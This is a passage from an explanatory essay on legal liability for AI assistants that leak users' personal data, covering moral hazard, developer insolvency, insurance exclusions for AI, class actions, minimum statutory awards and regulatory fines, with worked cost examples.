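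A gentler response is to filter out personal data. OpenAI tries to remove personal details before contractors read chats. Guo and colleagues found that the agents they tested leaked card numbers far less often than personal preferences. Liability may partly explain the difference, but card numbers are also easy for software to recognise.

Too much liability could make an assistant less useful. In the worked example, a developer that bears the whole loss pays $70 a year for each user, in care and compensation. It can add $70 to a subscription, but a free app that earns $30 a year from each user would have to charge, refuse medical letters or close. Closing would be sensible if the app were worth less to people than it cost, but wasteful if it saved them hours of work. Buiten and colleagues observe that companies may do too little of a useful activity if they pay for all the harm it causes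 but don't collect all the benefits it creates. They add that liability can encourage safer designs, which make people more willing to use a product.

Some developers have withdrawn from a market, at least for a time. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, until its changes satisfied the regulator. In 2024 Meta held back an AI model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after families sued it over harm to their children.

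These companies were responding to regulators or to suits over other harms, not to claims for leaked data. A study of ordinary apps gives a better idea of the possible scale. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been careless with data, and people are better off without those, but the fall in new apps is harder to welcome. By contrast, the UK regulator found no evidence that payment firms left the market because of the refund rule, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

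### Users who stop taking care

If the developer always pays, users may stop protecting themselves, which economists call *moral hazard*. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, Bernard Hogan-Howe, then the head of London's police, said that banks should not refund victims of online fraud because doing so "rewards" them for being lax. Anderson wrote to *The Times* to object.

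In the original example moral hazard does no harm, because the user's precaution costs more than it saves. In the merger example moral hazard wastes $55, the difference between $70 and $15. A court can prevent this by reducing the award to a user who uploads an obviously secret file for no reason. In case B the patient can't take any precaution, so full compensation doesn't make the patient less careful.

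The British refund rule seems to have caused little of this moral hazard so far. Over the first 18 months, according to PSR (2026), payment firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, though that figure may partly reflect how leniently the firms applied the standard. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the level of scams. But a survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and it can't make people less careful if they don't know about it. Moral hazard could still grow as more people learn of the rule.

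Users of assistants have a further reason to stay careful, because compensation can't undo a disclosure. A refund restores a scam victim's money, but strangers will still know a patient's diagnosis after the patient receives $10,000.

### Companies that cannot pay

A developer ignores the part of a loss that it could never pay. Suppose a company has 1,000 users and $1 million in assets, and a fault has a 2% chance each year of exposing every user's data, for a total loss of $10 million. Spending $20 per user, or $20,000, would cut the chance to 0.5% and prevent $150,000 of expected loss. But the company can lose no more than $1 million, so its own expected loss would fall by only $15,000. Even under strict liability, it would save money by leaving the fault alone.

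AI companies do go bankrupt, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would at least pay the victims. But Buiten and colleagues warn that insurance also weakens the insured company's incentive to prevent harm. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging less for safer products. If the premium were $200 per user with a shared memory and $50 with a separate one, the developer would spend the $20 to separate them. To set such prices, an insurer must be able to inspect the product.

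Some insurers want to avoid covering AI. Late in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. These policies often already excluded leaks of personal data, so a clinic would need separate cyber insurance and would have to check whether that excludes AI too.

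Insurers can usually cover accidents that strike one customer at a time, because claims arrive at a fairly steady rate, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A few firms do sell AI cover, including Armilla, which launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. If a policy excludes data leaks caused by AI, a rich developer has more reason to take care, because it has to pay for leaks itself. If the developer is poor, the exclusion mainly leaves victims unpaid.

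### Losses too small to sue over

A developer also gives less weight to losses that nobody will claim. In the original example, $20 of care saves the developer $150 only if every victim recovers in full. If 10% do, it saves $15, and the developer saves money by ignoring the risk. The $20 is worth spending only if more than about 13% of victims recover their loss. With smaller losses, few people would sue.

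Class actions combine many small claims into one lawsuit. Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti, in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), studied American federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a company being sued were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and more than six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Offering credit monitoring is therefore a cheap way for companies to reduce their risk of being sued after a leak, but it does little for a patient whose diagnosis was exposed.

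Federal courts also turn away people who can't show a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages for the false label. By the same reasoning, a user whose chat reached a stranger could probably sue, but one whose chat sat on an open server that nobody visited might not be able to.

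Legislatures can make small claims worth bringing by setting a minimum award. California lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, if a company's poor security lets someone steal certain unencrypted data, including medical information linked to a name. For 10,000 users, that is at least $1 million. Individual payments can still be small, but the total matters more for the company's incentives. The credit agency Equifax agreed to set aside up to $425 million for the about 147 million Americans whose data it exposed in 2017, which is less than $3 each.

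Regulators can fine a company even if no victim comes forward, but only if they find the leak. If they catch one leak in four, a fine has to be four times the harm to have the same effect as making the company pay for the harm every time. Darapaneni and colleagues put the total of GDPR fines since 2018 at more than €7 billion, so large penalties are possible, but some are tiny. The South Korean penalties on Scatter Lab, the maker of Iruda, came to about 15 cents for each app user whose messages it had used. A company that expected to pay only that would have no financial reason to spend a dollar per user on protection.
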